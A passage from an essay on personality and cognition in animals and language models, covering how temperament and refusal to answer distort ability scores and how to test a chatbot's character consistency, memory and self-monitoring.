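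Consistent individual differences don't require sophisticated cognition. Sea anemones have a net of nerves but no brain, yet Mark Briffa and Julie Greenaway reported in 2011 that individual beadlet anemones differed consistently in how long they stayed closed after a disturbance. If such differences are enough for personality, then anemones have personalities, and having a personality doesn't show cognitive sophistication.

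Adolphs and Xu (2024), in *Which animals have personality?*, argue that we should speak of personality only when an animal's behaviour lets us infer a sufficiently rich set of psychological processes, including emotions and thoughts, so they would use another word for what anemones have. By their definition, anything with a personality has a fairly sophisticated mind. But we can't use this definition to infer the mind from the personality, because we would have to establish the psychological processes first. A chatbot's charming manner would show only that it seems to have a personality.

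### Temperament as a distortion of ability tests

Personality can also affect a test score without being related to the ability. Suppose two birds can each open a puzzle box in five minutes, and the tester allows ten. The bold bird starts after one minute and finishes after six. The shy bird watches the unfamiliar box for seven minutes and runs out of time. The tester records that one bird can solve the problem and the other can't. If the tester had left the box in the cage the day before, or started the clock at the first touch, both birds would have passed.

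A correlation between boldness and problem-solving could therefore come entirely from the time limit. Something similar could explain a result in guppies, which are safer from predators in a larger shoal. Lucon-Xiccato and Dadda (2017), in *Personality and Cognition*, found that sociable guppies were worse than others at choosing the larger of two shoals. They may have been worse at judging numbers, or they may have been keen enough on company to join whichever shoal they noticed first.

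Leaving out animals that don't take part makes the problem worse. *Personality and social environment predict cognitive performance in common marmosets* notes that researchers used to exclude such animals or treat them as outliers. If the missing animals are mostly shy, the average describes bold ones. *Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees* warns against drawing conclusions about a whole species from a few subjects for a similar reason.

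A language model's counterpart to shyness is declining to commit to an answer, as GPT-4 did on the faux pas questions. If two models can each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing, and one guesses on the other 30 while the other responds "I don't know", the one that guesses will get 7.5 more right on average.

| Scoring rule | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
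|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 77.5 | 70 |
| Right answers as a share of answers given | 77.5% | 100% |
| Right answers minus a third of the wrong ones | 70 | 70 |

The first rule rewards guessing, and the second rewards leaving questions blank so strongly that a model could get a perfect score by answering only one easy question. The third rule gives the two models equal scores, because the penalty for 22.5 wrong answers cancels the 7.5 points that one model gained by guessing, but this holds only for blind guesses. A model that can rule out two of the options will gain by guessing even with the penalty, and that gain is probably deserved, since ruling out options takes some knowledge.

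The choice of rule also matters in real studies. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals from their error rates, except on questions about conspiracy theories, where they counted a refusal as correct. If warmth training also changed how often a model refused to answer, that could explain part of the change in its error rate. They report refusal rates separately, so readers can check this.

### Keeping a character consistent

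The best argument for inferring sophistication from personality concerns long conversations, since almost any program can make a single good joke. If a character says early on that she is 19, works in a bakery and has fallen out with her brother, she shouldn't mention her grandchildren an hour later or ask her brother for a lift without some explanation. Playing her well seems to require memory for what she has said and some monitoring of what she is about to say. It also requires a sense of what she would know, because explaining the proof of a difficult theorem would be out of character for her even if the proof were correct.

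This is a better argument than the one from charm, because it predicts something ELIZA can't do. The 15-minute Turing tests give it some support. Conversations had a median of 22 messages, which gave GPT-5 and Llama many chances to contradict themselves, and judges still chose them as the human more than half the time.

How much consistency proves depends on what stays consistent. A consistent manner is easy to produce. A simple program can call everyone "my dear", and a fine-tuned model can keep up a cheerful tone without checking anything. Keeping facts consistent is harder, but the model's prompt normally includes the earlier conversation and the description of the character, so the model can look back at the text instead of retaining it, as it can in a digit span test. A model might also seem consistent because it always gives the likeliest answer. If it tends to call any baker's brother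 Tom, it can give that name twice without referring to its first answer.

A tester can check for that last problem by asking the same questions in a new conversation. If the model still calls the brother Tom, the matching answers are not evidence that it used what it had said before. It is better to give the character unlikely details chosen at random, such as a brother named Ignatius who repairs church organs, and ask about them much later in different words. With ten possible names, ten possible jobs and ten possible home towns, a system guessing at random would get all three right once in 1,000 attempts on average.

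Testing memory also requires removing the early part of the conversation from the prompt before asking about details from it, so that a chatbot can pass only if its harness has stored them. The tester can find out how well the storage works by including more details and waiting longer before asking about them.

To test self-monitoring, the tester can edit the conversation record so that one of the model's replies contradicts an earlier one. For example, Ignatius might repair organs in the third reply and drive a bus in the tenth. A system that monitors what it has said should notice and correct the mistake without anyone pointing it out. The tester also needs unedited conversations, to measure how often the model "corrects" things that were right. A further set of conversations should put the same contradiction in the user's messages. If the model catches the contradiction equally often in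 its own replies and in the user's messages, it is good at checking text for contradictions but hasn't shown any special ability to monitor itself.

Human raters should not score these tests from the original transcripts, because they may be more lenient with a likeable character. Another program can first rewrite the replies in flat prose, and the raters can then count the contradictions without knowing which model or character produced them.
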